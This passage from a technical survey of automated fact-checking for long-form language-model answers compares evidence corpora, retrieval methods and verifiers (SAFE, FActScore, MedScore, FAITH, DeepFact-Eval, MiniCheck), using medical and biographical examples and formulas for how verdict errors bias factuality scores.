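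Vladika and Matthes attribute Wikipedia's advantage to its use of systematic reviews, which gather and weigh all the studies on a question. One claim they tested was that ginkgo extract relieves tinnitus, a ringing in the ears. The PubMed search returned a 1998 paper that described ginkgo as a treatment for tinnitus, so the program accepted the claim. Wikipedia's article cited systematic reviews that had found no evidence of a benefit, so the program correctly rejected the claim when it used Wikipedia.

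Their explanation does not fit every example. The program wrongly accepted the claim that regular vitamin C prevents colds after reading the PubMed abstract of a systematic review from Cochrane, an organisation known for such reviews. The source was good, but the program relied on a sentence about how long colds last and how severe they are, not about preventing them.

*The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking* (2021) had also found that no single source suits every task. Wikipedia led to more accurate verdicts than Google on some sets of claims and less accurate ones on others.

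### Medical literature and textbooks

The passages in MedScore came from MedCorp, a collection that Xiong, Jin and colleagues built to help language models answer medical questions (*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, 2024). It combines 23.9 million PubMed abstracts, about 9,300 articles from the clinical reference StatPearls, 18 textbooks and Wikipedia. The PubMed part has only abstracts, so a dose or side effect that appears only in the body of a paper is missing.

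Xiong and colleagues found that a poorly matched source can be worse than none. GPT-3.5 answered 36.0% of the PubMedQA questions correctly without retrieved passages, 66.2% with passages from PubMed found by a standard keyword search, and only 27.6% with passages from StatPearls. PubMed has an advantage on these questions because they come from PubMed papers. On questions from the US medical licensing examination, the choice of source hardly mattered. GPT-3.5 scored 65.0% without passages, 63.7% with PubMed and 65.7% with StatPearls.

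Huang and colleagues tested the three medical parts of MedCorp separately on MedScore's AskDocsAI claims, with five passages per claim.

| Corpus | Number of passages | Score |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 23.9 million | 66.6% |
| StatPearls | 301,200 | 69.3% |
| Textbooks | 125,800 | 68.9% |
| StatPearls and textbooks | 427,000 | 70.0% |
| All three | 24.3 million | 66.9% |

Adding PubMed to StatPearls and the textbooks lowered the score by three points. The larger corpus still contained all the evidence in the smaller one, but PubMed supplied 91% of the passages that reached the verifier, displacing passages from the other two sources. An abstract about one trial is often on the right subject without stating the general advice that a doctor gives a patient.

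The researchers kept all three parts to have as many reliable sources as possible. The test shows that the size of a corpus poorly predicts how much of an answer it will support. It can't show which corpus gave the most accurate verdicts, because nobody labelled the claims as true or false.

### Checking claims against a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between concepts instead of as sentences. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) uses one in its framework, FAITH, which is unrelated to the alignment method of the same name. The graph is the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which merges more than 200 medical vocabularies into 3.4 million concepts with over 23 million relationships.

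GPT-4o first turns the answer into triples, such as "dry cough, is a symptom of, bronchiectasis" (a lung disease). FAITH then looks up each medical term in UMLS, which gives the same code to synonyms and to spelling variants such as "haemoptysis" and "hemoptysis" (coughing up blood). If either medical term in a triple has no match, FAITH labels the claim unverifiable and leaves it out of the score.

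For the remaining claims, the program finds the shortest path between the two concepts. The score for a path with n links is

claim score = S / (g₁/u₁ + … + gₙ₋₁/uₙ₋₁ + 1/uₙ)

S measures how similar in meaning the relations along the path are to the relation in the claim. Each u measures how closely a link's relation is associated with the claim's relation in the graph as a whole. Each g is a penalty for passing through an intermediate concept. The penalty grows with the number and importance of that concept's connections, because a general concept such as "disease" can link almost anything.

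Suppose S is 0.9 and every u is 1. A direct link scores 0.9. A path through one specialised concept, with g close to 1, scores about 0.9/2, or 0.45. If the intermediate concept is so general that g is 2.7, the score falls to 0.24. FAITH averages the claim scores to give the whole answer a score between −1 and 1. A negative score suggests that the answer contradicts the graph.

This approach lets a reader inspect the path behind every score, and the wording of the answer has little effect on the result. Its scores also followed clinicians' ratings more closely than the competing methods' scores did. But much medical advice does not fit into a triple. "Ibuprofen, is safe in, pregnancy" has no place for the month of pregnancy, and the ankle reply's advice would lose its time limit and its condition about bearing weight. Qualifiers like TriQua's would help only if the graph recorded the same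 conditions.

Zhou and colleagues include the measure of meaning so that a link marked "contraindication" will not support a claim that a drug is suitable. The measure may fail to prevent this because it compares the relations using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Opposites often have similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts.

Leaving out unmatched claims can also hide errors. If a chatbot invents a drug, the name will match nothing in UMLS and FAITH will leave the claim out of the average, whereas FActScore would count it as unsupported. But FAITH also does not penalise an answer for mentioning a real drug that is too new for the graph.

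Zhou and colleagues tested how much the graph's quality matters by damaging it. Results got worse when they deleted a random fifth of the concepts or added false links equal in number to a fifth of the existing ones. They do not report the same harm from deleting a fifth of the links, perhaps because FAITH could usually find another path. If so, a good score may depend more on two concepts being closely connected than on the graph containing the fact itself. Replacing UMLS with other medical graphs changed the performance but not the order in which the language models ranked.

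### Old, conflicting and local advice

Medical sources often remain available after they go out of date. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, compared Cochrane's conclusions on 1,535 questions it had reviewed more than once. The conclusion had changed for 512 of them, a third. For example, a 2011 review found it unclear whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 there was enough evidence for a small benefit, which doctors had to weigh against the risk of resistant bacteria.

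PubMed holds both abstracts, so a claim that the antibiotics can help would count as unsupported if the search returned the 2011 version and as supported if it returned the 2019 version. In 237 of the 512 cases, the earlier verdict was insufficient evidence, so scoring against an old corpus will often mark claims as unsupported when later research has confirmed them.

Relying on a model's memory instead of a search can also produce outdated verdicts. Vladika and colleagues asked eight models the 512 questions without giving them any sources, and the models gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of cases. Older reviews have had more time to spread across the web, and they appeared more often than newer ones in the training data of the one model whose data the researchers could inspect.

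Those models date from 2023 to early 2025, but a later test found a milder form of the same weakness. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about differences between successive guidelines from the same medical society. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. Across the models, accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines got newer, rather than dropping suddenly at the end of the training data. Search tools did not reliably help, with effects ranging from a 3% loss to a 14% gain.

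Checking a doctor's past decision requires the guideline that applied at the time, which may not be the newest one. The Korean Society for the Study of Obesity, for example, has revised its treatment guideline as new drugs became available, and a treatment that was appropriate under its 2018 version may no longer be recommended in 2024. The models in Guan and colleagues' study were much worse at recalling old recommendations than current ones, so what they recall would be a poor reference for checking past decisions.

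Current guidelines can also conflict. *ARCagent* (2026) uses the example of ME/CFS, an illness that causes severe fatigue and often gets worse after exertion. Britain's 2007 guideline recommended gradually increasing exercise for many patients, but the 2021 guideline that replaced it tells doctors not to offer such programmes. The paper notes that standard retrieval returns the most relevant passage without any warning that another authority disagrees. It proposes a register of known conflicts, which the search step checks before ranking the evidence.

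In *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), six open models answered biomedical questions after reading one correct document and one that contradicted it. Swapping the order of the documents changed the models' answers and their confidence. A verifier with the same weakness could accept or reject a claim because of the order of its search results, so showing it both sides does not ensure a reliable verdict.

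Some sources disagree because guidance differs by region, and neither side is mistaken. Since 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force has recommended a mammogram every two years from the age of 40. England's screening programme invites women every three years from the age of 50. American guidance therefore supports the claim that breast screening should start at 40, while English practice contradicts it. MedCorp may favour the American view in such cases, since *MRAG* (2026) describes the standard collection of 18 medical textbooks as important reading for the US licensing examination.

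### What a corpus needs before a score means anything

The corpus must first support most of the true claims a good answer would make. An evaluator can test this by scoring answers that experts have confirmed as correct. If only 75% of their claims pass, a perfect answer will score about 75%, and the difference between 70% and 75% may not reflect the subject model's accuracy. MedScore's 70.1% for answers based on doctors' replies is a rough estimate of such a ceiling, although nobody confirmed that every reply was correct.

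Coverage must also be similar for the answers under comparison. If no false claims pass, the expected score is

score = share of claims that are true × share of true claims that the corpus supports

Suppose one chatbot answers questions about rare diseases and 90% of its claims are true, but the corpus supports only 60% of those true claims. It will score 54%. Another chatbot answers questions about common diseases, where 70% of its claims are true and the corpus supports 90% of those. It will score 63% and appear more accurate. Giving both chatbots the same questions removes most of this problem, but one may still state more obscure facts than the other.

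The reader must also be able to accept the source as an authority for that question, patient, country and time. For advice to the public, this probably means current national guidelines and drug leaflets, supplemented by research papers for questions the guidelines leave open. The evaluator needs to save a dated copy of the source, because nobody can reproduce a score against a website that has changed.

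Finally, the evaluator needs a rule for handling conflicts between sources, fixed before scoring begins. The evaluator might prefer the latest systematic review to a single trial, or a national guideline to a foreign one, and report separately any claims on which equally good sources disagree. Without such a rule, which side of a medical dispute counts as correct depends on how the search engine ranks the sources.

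## Retrieving evidence and what retrieval misses

MedScore's medical corpus contains 24.3 million passages, but the verifier receives only ten of them for each claim. If the search step picks the wrong ten, even a perfect verifier lacks the evidence to judge the claim, however good the corpus is.

### Keyword, dense and reranked search

Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the claim. The usual formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight than common ones, adds less for each further repetition of a word, and adjusts for the length of the passage. In "Ibuprofen is safe throughout pregnancy", "ibuprofen" therefore counts for far more than "safe". Keyword search works well for names, drugs and dates, but it can miss a passage about "NSAIDs in the third trimester", which shares no words with the claim even though ibuprofen is an NSAID and the third trimester is the end of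 pregnancy.

Dense search compares embeddings instead of words and returns the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the claim's. It can match "high blood pressure" to "hypertension". It is weaker on details because one embedding represents a whole passage, and a different dose or an added "not" may barely change it.

Reranking adds a slower second step. The program first fetches perhaps a hundred candidate passages by either method. A model then reads the claim together with each candidate and reorders the candidates by relevance. Reading millions of passages this way would take too long, so the model reads only those candidates and can't recover a passage that the first search missed.

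All these methods look for passages that resemble the claim, whether or not they support it. This helps to expose false claims, because a passage that contradicts a claim, such as "Do not take ibuprofen in late pregnancy", can closely resemble it, but it doesn't help when a source doesn't address the claim, because no passage lists what the source leaves out.

### How FActScore, MedScore and SAFE search

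The evaluator already knows whom each biography describes, so FActScore takes its five passages only from that person's Wikipedia page, using a dense retriever called GTR. This makes the search easy but excludes evidence on other pages. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of Lanny Flaherty which mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Wikipedia confirms this on the film's page but not on Flaherty's, so FActScore rejects a true claim.

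A reply to a patient doesn't correspond to a single reference page, so MedScore searches the entire medical corpus for evidence about each claim. It uses MedCPT, a dense retriever trained on PubMed search logs.

SAFE, short for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, searches the web. Wei, Yang and colleagues published it in 2024. It works in five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
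2. It rewrites each claim to stand alone.
3. It discards claims that are irrelevant to the question.
4. For each remaining claim, it writes a Google query, looks at the results and writes another, up to five by default. The program keeps the top three results for each query.
5. The model decides whether the results support the claim.

The model never opens the web pages. It reads only the snippets, the line or two of text that Google shows under each result.

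### SAFE's agreement with people

Wei and colleagues ran SAFE on about 16,000 claims that people had labelled for the FActScore study, and it matched the human label on 72% of them. The researchers then rechecked a random 100 of the disagreements with the whole web available and sided with SAFE in 76.

If SAFE was right whenever it agreed with the annotators, these figures imply that it was right about 93% of the time. That is probably too high, since SAFE and the annotators could both be wrong about the same claim and the researchers rechecked only disagreements. The recheck also judged whether claims were true, while the annotators had to judge whether Wikipedia supported them. Annotators who rejected a true claim that Wikipedia omits had therefore followed their instructions correctly.

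Zhao and colleagues ran a fairer test. Three students with full access to the web labelled 786 claims from 18 biographies by three newer models, and the majority label counted as correct. All three agreed on 685 claims. The researchers compared FActScore and SAFE with their own system, BAFE, which checks each claim against a Wikipedia page and searches Google only if the page does not support it. BAFE makes one query per claim and reads the titles and snippets of five results.

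| System | Agreement with the majority label | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

FActScore's figure is low mostly because its corpus is narrow, whereas the students could accept evidence from anywhere. BAFE led SAFE by about 38 claims in a small test run by BAFE's own designers. It is more surprising that SAFE's extra queries helped so little.

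One of SAFE's mistakes concerned the film *City of God*, which received four Academy Award nominations. The search queries kept returning the same snippet from an awards page, which listed the film's total for all awards as "75 wins & 50 nominations". The verifier took 50 as the number of Academy Award nominations and rejected the true claim. SAFE also rejected the claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. His Wikipedia page describes his stage career over several paragraphs, but none of the snippets SAFE retrieved described it.

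Plain agreement can also look high when most claims are true. Wang and colleagues found that SAFE's balanced accuracy on biographies was only 58.7%, where a verifier that accepts every claim would score 50%. Their runs seem to have used about one search per claim instead of five, so this figure may understate SAFE's accuracy.

### Why a better search engine barely helped FActScore

Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts by their best verifier, ChatGPT with retrieved passages. In 70% of them, the passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. In another 17%, the right passage was retrieved but other passages led ChatGPT to the wrong label, and it gave the correct one when shown the right passage alone. Two claims needed more context, one error was the annotator's, and ChatGPT misjudged only one claim even when given just the right passage. With 30 cases, the true share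 for missing evidence could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%, but it was clearly the main problem.

Changing the retriever had little effect on the accuracy of the verdicts in *FActScore*. The paper replaced GTR with BM25 and with a larger version of GTR, using Inst-LLAMA as the verifier, and the verdicts' F1 score changed by at most 0.7 points for any of the three subject models.

Part of the explanation is probably that all three retrievers searched the same page. Five passages of up to 256 tokens cover most of a short Wikipedia article, so the retrievers often had few other passages to choose from. The more important reason is that many false claims have no refuting passage for even a better retriever to find. PerplexityAI's biography of the actress Julia Faye listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among her notable films. Her Wikipedia page does not mention the film, and the film's page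 does not mention her. Someone who has read both pages can reasonably reject the claim, but a verifier given only five passages cannot determine whether other passages support it.

Today's models can read a whole Wikipedia page at once, which removes this obstacle for most biographies. But a claim's absence from a source is evidence against it only if the source would include the claim if it were true. A list of an actor's films comes close to that standard, but a textbook chapter on headaches leaves out many true things about them.

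### Medical claims that match nothing, or too much

Huang and colleagues found two kinds of error in MedScore's verdicts, both caused by its search. MedScore rejects some true claims because the search finds no matching passage, and it accepts some vague claims because too many passages seem to fit.

With five passages per claim, the verifier rejected about 33% of the AskDocsAI claims in an average answer. Since over 70% of the rejections were for lack of direct evidence, the problem affected roughly 23% of all claims. More passages helped, with diminishing returns:

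| Passages per claim | Score | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.9% | 54 minutes |
| 10 | 70.1% | 76 minutes |
| 15 | 71.3% | 86 minutes |
| 20 | 72.2% | 108 minutes |
| 25 | 72.8% | 144 minutes |

Retrieving 25 passages instead of five raised the score by six points, closing about a quarter of the gap caused by missing evidence. The rest of the evidence ranked below the top 25 or was not in the corpus.

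Some of the six points may not be improvement. Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that the search finds real support for a claim, but also that it matches a vague claim to a passage that only seems to fit. Thousands of passages resemble "Ibuprofen is helpful for headaches", and almost none of them concern a woman who is seven months pregnant. Because the splitter dropped her pregnancy from the claim, the search does not look for passages that mention it.

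Missing evidence can raise or lower the score, depending on the verifier. MedScore's verifier tended to reject claims it could not settle, while ChatGPT in the FActScore study more often accepted them.

### Why biographies are the easy case

A biography has one subject, and most of Wikipedia's information about that subject is on one page. If the page gives a birth date, a single sentence from it is enough to check a claim about when the person was born.

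Evidence about a treatment is spread over many trials, each of which tested a particular dose on a particular group of people. For example, trials in people who have already had a heart attack support the claim "Low-dose aspirin prevents heart attacks", while large trials in healthy older people found little benefit and more bleeding. Passages from both groups of trials resemble the claim about equally well. If the ten closest passages all come from the first group, the verifier will accept the claim, even if the chatbot was advising a healthy 75-year-old. To judge the claim properly, the verifier would need details about the person asking, and it would have to find the trials on similar people and weigh them against each other. A systematic review does some of this work, but a similarity search won't necessarily rank the review above a single trial.

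ElementCheck, which judges simple sentences whole and breaks up complicated ones, showed a similar difference when Wang and colleagues ran it with five language models. Its balanced accuracy was 74% to 77% on biographies but 56% to 63% on answers about catalysis, a branch of chemistry. Four of the five models also did worse on answers about vaccine adjuvants, ingredients that strengthen the immune response, than on biographies. Retrieval is not the only possible cause, since the datasets also differ in how experts labelled them. The adjuvant set is also small, with 69 answers.

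### Reading whole pages

Search snippets can leave out too much, so *FaStFact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) downloads the full text of web pages and searches within it for evidence. Because downloading takes time, FaStFact first has the model judge each claim from memory, and it searches only when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), which uses FaStFact to check summaries, gives that threshold as 0.995.

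Independent tests provide little evidence that FaStFact's full pages help. When Wang and colleagues replaced them with ten Google snippets, balanced accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.0%. But with GPT-4o-mini, FaStFact made fewer than five searches for the 17 claims in an average answer, so most verdicts came from the model's memory and changing the evidence could not affect them. Relying on memory also seems risky in medicine, where models often recall outdated findings with no sign that anything has changed.

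*VeriFastScore* (2025) saves time in a different way, by searching once per sentence instead of once per claim. A trained model then splits the whole answer into claims and judges them in a single call. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, it used about 20 searches per answer, compared with 34 for VeriScore. Claims from the same sentence share search results, so a sentence that makes several unrelated claims may get good evidence for only some of them.

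### Searching again for what is missing

ElementCheck starts with one search and ten snippets per sentence. It searches again only for the parts of complicated sentences that the first results don't settle.

Wang and colleagues compared this with simply providing more evidence. They used GPT-4o-mini and turned off the rule that sends simple sentences straight to a verdict. In the full-page condition, the program downloaded five pages and used BM25 to pick the five most relevant chunks.

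| Evidence | Second search | Supported sentences accepted | Unsupported sentences rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 snippets | No | 94.5% | 16.1% | 55.3% |
| 20 snippets | No | 97.0% | 10.9% | 53.9% |
| Full pages | No | 93.3% | 8.9% | 51.1% |
| 10 snippets | Yes | 88.9% | 52.0% | 70.5% |
| 20 snippets | Yes | 90.7% | 43.2% | 67.0% |
| Full pages | Yes | 89.7% | 41.4% | 65.6% |

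Doubling the number of snippets made the verifier accept more of the supported sentences, but also more of the unsupported ones. This is a reason to distrust the rise in MedScore's score when it retrieves more passages, although the two results come from different verifiers and texts.

The second search more than tripled the share of unsupported sentences that the verifier caught. Some of that gain probably comes from a stricter procedure rather than better evidence, because with the second search on, the verifier judges each sentence piece by piece and rejects the whole sentence if one piece fails. That would also explain why it wrongly rejected more supported sentences. Even so, a second search aimed at a specific gap looks far more useful than extra results from the first.

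Most sentences don't need the extra work. With the rule for simple sentences turned back on, the share of sentences that went through the second stage fell from 59% to 21%, and balanced accuracy rose slightly to 71.3%. ElementCheck then needed about 21 searches per answer.

### Checking research reports

AI research assistants such as those from OpenAI and Google write long reports that draw on dozens of papers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built a verifier for such reports and a set of labelled sentences to test it. The reports in the test set cover five fields, including public health.

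The verifier DeepFact-Eval uses the whole report as context for the sentence it is checking, generates several different search queries, and summarises each document it finds. It then uses follow-up questions to recover details the summary left out of each document, such as the conditions of an experiment. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches again.

The table shows results with GPT-4.1 on 621 sentences. GPT-Researcher is an open-source research assistant that the researchers turned into a verifier.

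| Verifier | Correct verdicts | Accepted sentences that were supported | Supported sentences accepted | Cost per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten sentences at a time | 76.3% | 76.4% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | $1.16 |

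About 60% of the sentences are supported, so accepting every sentence would have beaten both SAFE and VeriScore. Both systems rejected most of the supported sentences because the evidence was spread across a document and no single snippet contained it. GPT-Researcher made the opposite error, accepting sentences when the sources were only on the same topic. MedScore's verifier made both errors. Giving GPT-Researcher a larger search budget raised its cost to $0.28 and lowered its accuracy slightly, to 68.3%. DeepFact-Eval reached 87.2% with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.1.

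The labels call for some caution. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited specialists with PhD-level training to check reports in their own fields, and included 143 hidden test sentences whose correct labels were already known. Working alone, the specialists labelled only 60.8% of these correctly. In at least 33 of their 56 mistakes, they missed an error the researchers had planted. The specialists then reviewed the arguments of AI verifiers that disagreed with them, and after three rounds their accuracy reached 90.9%. Two of the three verifiers were versions of DeepFact-Eval, so the final labels may favour it.

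Results on older datasets suggest that DeepFact-Eval also works elsewhere. It matched 84.6% of the original labels on SciFact, and after reviewing the disagreements, the researchers put its accuracy at 94.7%. But as in the validation of SAFE, they rechecked only the cases where the system and the labels differed, which could raise the score but not lower it.

Cost limits where people can use such a system. At $1.16 per sentence, checking a 20-sentence reply would cost about $23, while SAFE checks a whole biography for roughly 50 cents. Checking ten sentences together reduces the $23 to about $4 but lowers accuracy by seven points.

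## Deciding whether the evidence supports a claim

A verifier decides whether the retrieved passages support the claim. The choice of verifier can change the cost of this step several hundredfold. It can also change the score by 20 points, even between verifiers that are about equally accurate, because one may accept unsupported claims while another rejects supported ones.

### Small trained models and large prompted ones

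The first automatic verifiers were entailment models. Researchers train these on pairs of short texts to decide whether the second text follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For instance, "Ibuprofen lowers a high temperature" entails "Ibuprofen reduces fever". Entailment models do worse when the evidence is spread across several sentences. In an example from *MiniCheck* (2024), a summary says that experts reject the airlines' excuse that weather and labour problems are beyond their control. In the source interview, the expert says "Weather, I understand" and rejects only the excuse about labour. To detect the error, a verifier has to check the two excuses separately and combine remarks by two speakers.

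The researchers therefore trained small models on artificial examples of this kind. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported the fact only in combination, then a document containing both. Removing one of the sentences gave a very similar document that no longer supported the claim. The training set combined 14,000 examples made with this method and a related one with 21,000 from an entailment dataset. The table shows results on about 13,000 human-labelled test claims, where guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%.

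| Verifier | Type | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-NLI-Mixed | Entailment model | 61.0% | $7.39 |
| AlignScore | Earlier trained checker | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck | Trained checker | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-3.5 | Prompted model | 69.6% | $4.75 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Prompted model | 74.1% | $165 |
| GPT-4 | Prompted model | 75.3% | $107 |

MiniCheck nearly matched GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost, but neither was very accurate. Low cost also makes small checkers practical for training other models. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* used a later, 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck to reward its splitter during training.

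Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found that large models had a clearer advantage when their prompt included nine worked examples. The examples raised the macro-F1 of OpenAI's o1 from 85.4 to 88.7. The table breaks down the results for four verifiers. CoverBench includes tables and other structured data, and Hover requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles.

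| Verifier | All examples | SciFact | CoverBench | Hover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, nine examples | 88.7 | 93.2 | 75.1 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, nine examples | 86.5 | 89.8 | 74.0 | 81.6 |
| ClearCheck 8B | 83.8 | 87.5 | 66.0 | 81.0 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 81.2 | 89.8 | 59.3 | 74.9 |

MiniCheck was close to the large models on SciFact's research claims but fell well behind them when checking a claim meant combining evidence in several steps. Seo and colleagues built ClearCheck to narrow this gap, training it partly on chains of facts drawn from related Wikipedia articles. Current frontier models would probably beat o1 on this test. The test gave every verifier the right document, but a complete scoring system also has to find that document.

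### Judging the whole answer at once

VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches for a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims. VeriFastScore makes a single call to a Llama 3.1 8B model trained to reproduce VeriScore's list of claims and verdicts. *VeriFastScore* reports a 6.6-fold speedup, although its average times of 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 seconds for VeriFastScore imply about 4.5-fold.

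VeriFastScore's and VeriScore's scores correlate at 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for the averages of a dozen language models. The two systems agree less well on individual claims. VeriFastScore reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same verdict, gave about 18% a different verdict and missed 15%. These figures measure agreement with VeriScore rather than accuracy, and VeriFastScore may have learned VeriScore's mistakes. The next section covers a 2026 audit of VeriScore's verdicts.

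Wang and colleagues compared complete systems with human labels on one general and two scientific datasets. All the systems ran on GPT-4o-mini except VeriFastScore, which uses its own model. The token counts are for the general dataset only.

| System | Sentences that received a verdict | Balanced accuracy on those sentences | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 96.4% | 53.5% | 58,900 |
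| VeriFastScore | 87.9% | 58.4% | Not reported |
| FaStFact | 44.1% | 59.1% | 22,800 |
| VeriScore | 73.5% | 64.5% | 30,800 |
| ElementCheck | 80.9% | 64.8% | 25,400 |

VeriFastScore was about six points less accurate than VeriScore but covered more sentences. SAFE used the most text and had the lowest balanced accuracy. When the stronger GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-4o-mini, balanced accuracy was still only 63.7% for VeriScore and 65.2% for ElementCheck, although the sentences covered also changed.

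### Two labels or three

Many verifiers have only two labels, "supported" and "not supported". Like FActScore, the tests by Seo and colleagues and in *MiniCheck* merge "contradicted" and "not found" into "not supported". *MiniCheck* justifies this by noting that contradictions are rare in its test data, but in medical advice a rare contradiction may be the most dangerous claim in the answer.

A score that counts only supported claims doesn't show whether the sources contradict the other claims or don't mention them. Suppose two chatbots each make 100 claims about drugs, and the official leaflets support 90 from each. The leaflets contradict the first chatbot's other ten claims and don't mention the second's. Both score 90%, but the first has made ten errors and the second may have made none. The first result is a reason to correct the chatbot, and the second is a reason to extend the corpus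 or improve the search. The distinction matters for MedScore, which rejects most claims for lack of evidence.

The third label makes the verifier's task harder. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on shared sentences, it lowered balanced accuracy by about 17 points for ElementCheck and 23 for VeriScore. Part of the drop occurs because guessing is right half the time with two labels but only a third of the time with three. When scores are rescaled so that guessing is 0% and perfect accuracy is 100%, ElementCheck still fell from 48% to 36%, and VeriScore from 49% to 28%.

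Three-label counts are therefore more informative but less reliable. An evaluator can still use them to decide which claims a person should check first. In Wang and colleagues' system, the third label, "not enough information", covers both claims the sources don't address and claims with conflicting evidence.

### Memory and matching words

A verifier should judge a claim by the passages, but a language model also uses what it learned in training. Some of this knowledge is necessary, since a passage about H₂O can support a claim about water only if the reader knows they are the same thing. Seo and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which accepting the claim required knowing that "United" and "Red Devils" both meant the football club Manchester United. The model linked the names and accepted the claim, but an annotator who didn't know they meant the same club could reasonably have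 rejected it.

A verifier may judge a claim from memory instead of from the passage it was given. If its memory includes an outdated guideline, it may accept a claim that the current leaflet contradicts, and the report will incorrectly cite the leaflet as support. The verifier that wrongly identified Samuel Oboh as Nigerian made this kind of mistake. An evaluator can test for this by changing a detail in the passage, such as a dose. If the verifier still accepts the original claim, it isn't relying on the passage.

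Verifiers can also rely too much on the passage's wording. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five verifiers, including GPT-4 Turbo and three versions of MiniCheck. When unsupported claims in summaries and long answers shared many word pairs with the source, the verifiers caught only about half of them. They also wrongly rejected supported claims more often when the claims were heavily paraphrased. The first weakness also made ROUGE unreliable for radiology reports.

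### Errors in the tests of verifiers

Researchers rank verifiers by comparing their verdicts with human labels, and some of those labels are wrong. Seo and colleagues assembled 1,749 examples from 14 datasets and had four language models judge them. They kept the 344 examples in which a model disagreed with the human label and three automatic checks found nothing wrong with its reasoning. Two of the researchers then inspected each of these by hand.

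Of the 344 disagreements between the models and the labels, 117 came from wrong labels, 159 from ambiguous examples and 68 from clear mistakes by the models. The wrong labels made up 6.7% of the whole collection and the ambiguous examples 9.1%. Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples moved MiniCheck from second to fifth place among nine verifiers, while o1 rose from third to second.

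The new ranking may favour large language models. The researchers inspected only cases where such a model had disagreed with the label, so they could find wrong labels that lowered these models' scores but not wrong labels that raised them. They left the four models out of the ranking, but o1 may share many tendencies with the two OpenAI models among them. They also warn against applying the combined 16% to the original datasets, because they had already filtered out unclear statements and balanced the labels. The result still shows that a lead of one or two points on such a test is a poor reason to choose a verifier.

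### How verdict errors bias the score

Even with perfect labels, a single accuracy figure would not show how a verifier affects the score. Let p be the share of a model's claims that are true, s the share of true claims that the system accepts, and f the share of false claims that it accepts. Accepted true claims make up ps of the total, and accepted false claims make up (1 − p)f. The measured score m is their sum:

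m = ps + (1 − p)f

A true claim usually passes only if the corpus contains the evidence, the search finds it and the verifier judges it correctly. If these happen 95%, 88% and 90% of the time, each rate counting only the claims that passed the previous step, then

s ≈ 0.95 × 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.75

This is approximate because a verifier sometimes accepts a true claim without proper evidence. Suppose also that one false claim in ten passes, so f = 0.10. The table shows the scores of two hypothetical models.

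| Model and topics | p | s | f | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, common topics | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 68.5% |
| Model B, common topics | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 71.75% |
| Model B, rarer topics | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 62.25% |

Both models score more than 20 points below their true accuracy. On common topics, the gap between them also shrinks from 5 points to 3.25. The formula is equivalent to m = f + p(s − f), so any difference in p is multiplied by s − f, which is 0.65 here.

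On rarer topics Model B scores below Model A, the same reversal that uneven corpus coverage can cause. A smaller drop in s would also reverse the ranking. With f unchanged, Model B scores lower whenever s is below about 0.716.

The score can also be too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the bias changes direction when p equals f/(f + 1 − s). In the example above, this point is 29%, so the score is too low for any reasonably accurate model. With a more lenient verifier that accepts 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, the point is 75%, so the score is too high for models below that level and too low for models above it.

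An f of 0.10 is optimistic. The next table lists the acceptance rates that Wang and colleagues measured on general answers with three versions of ElementCheck. The last two columns use the formula to calculate the scores that models with 90% and 95% of their sentences supported would receive.

| System | Supported sentences accepted | Unsupported sentences accepted | Score at 90% | Score at 95% |
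|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one search | 94.5% | 83.9% | 93.5% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, full system | 86.5% | 44.0% | 82.3% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.1, full system | 67.0% | 20.2% | 62.3% | 64.7% |

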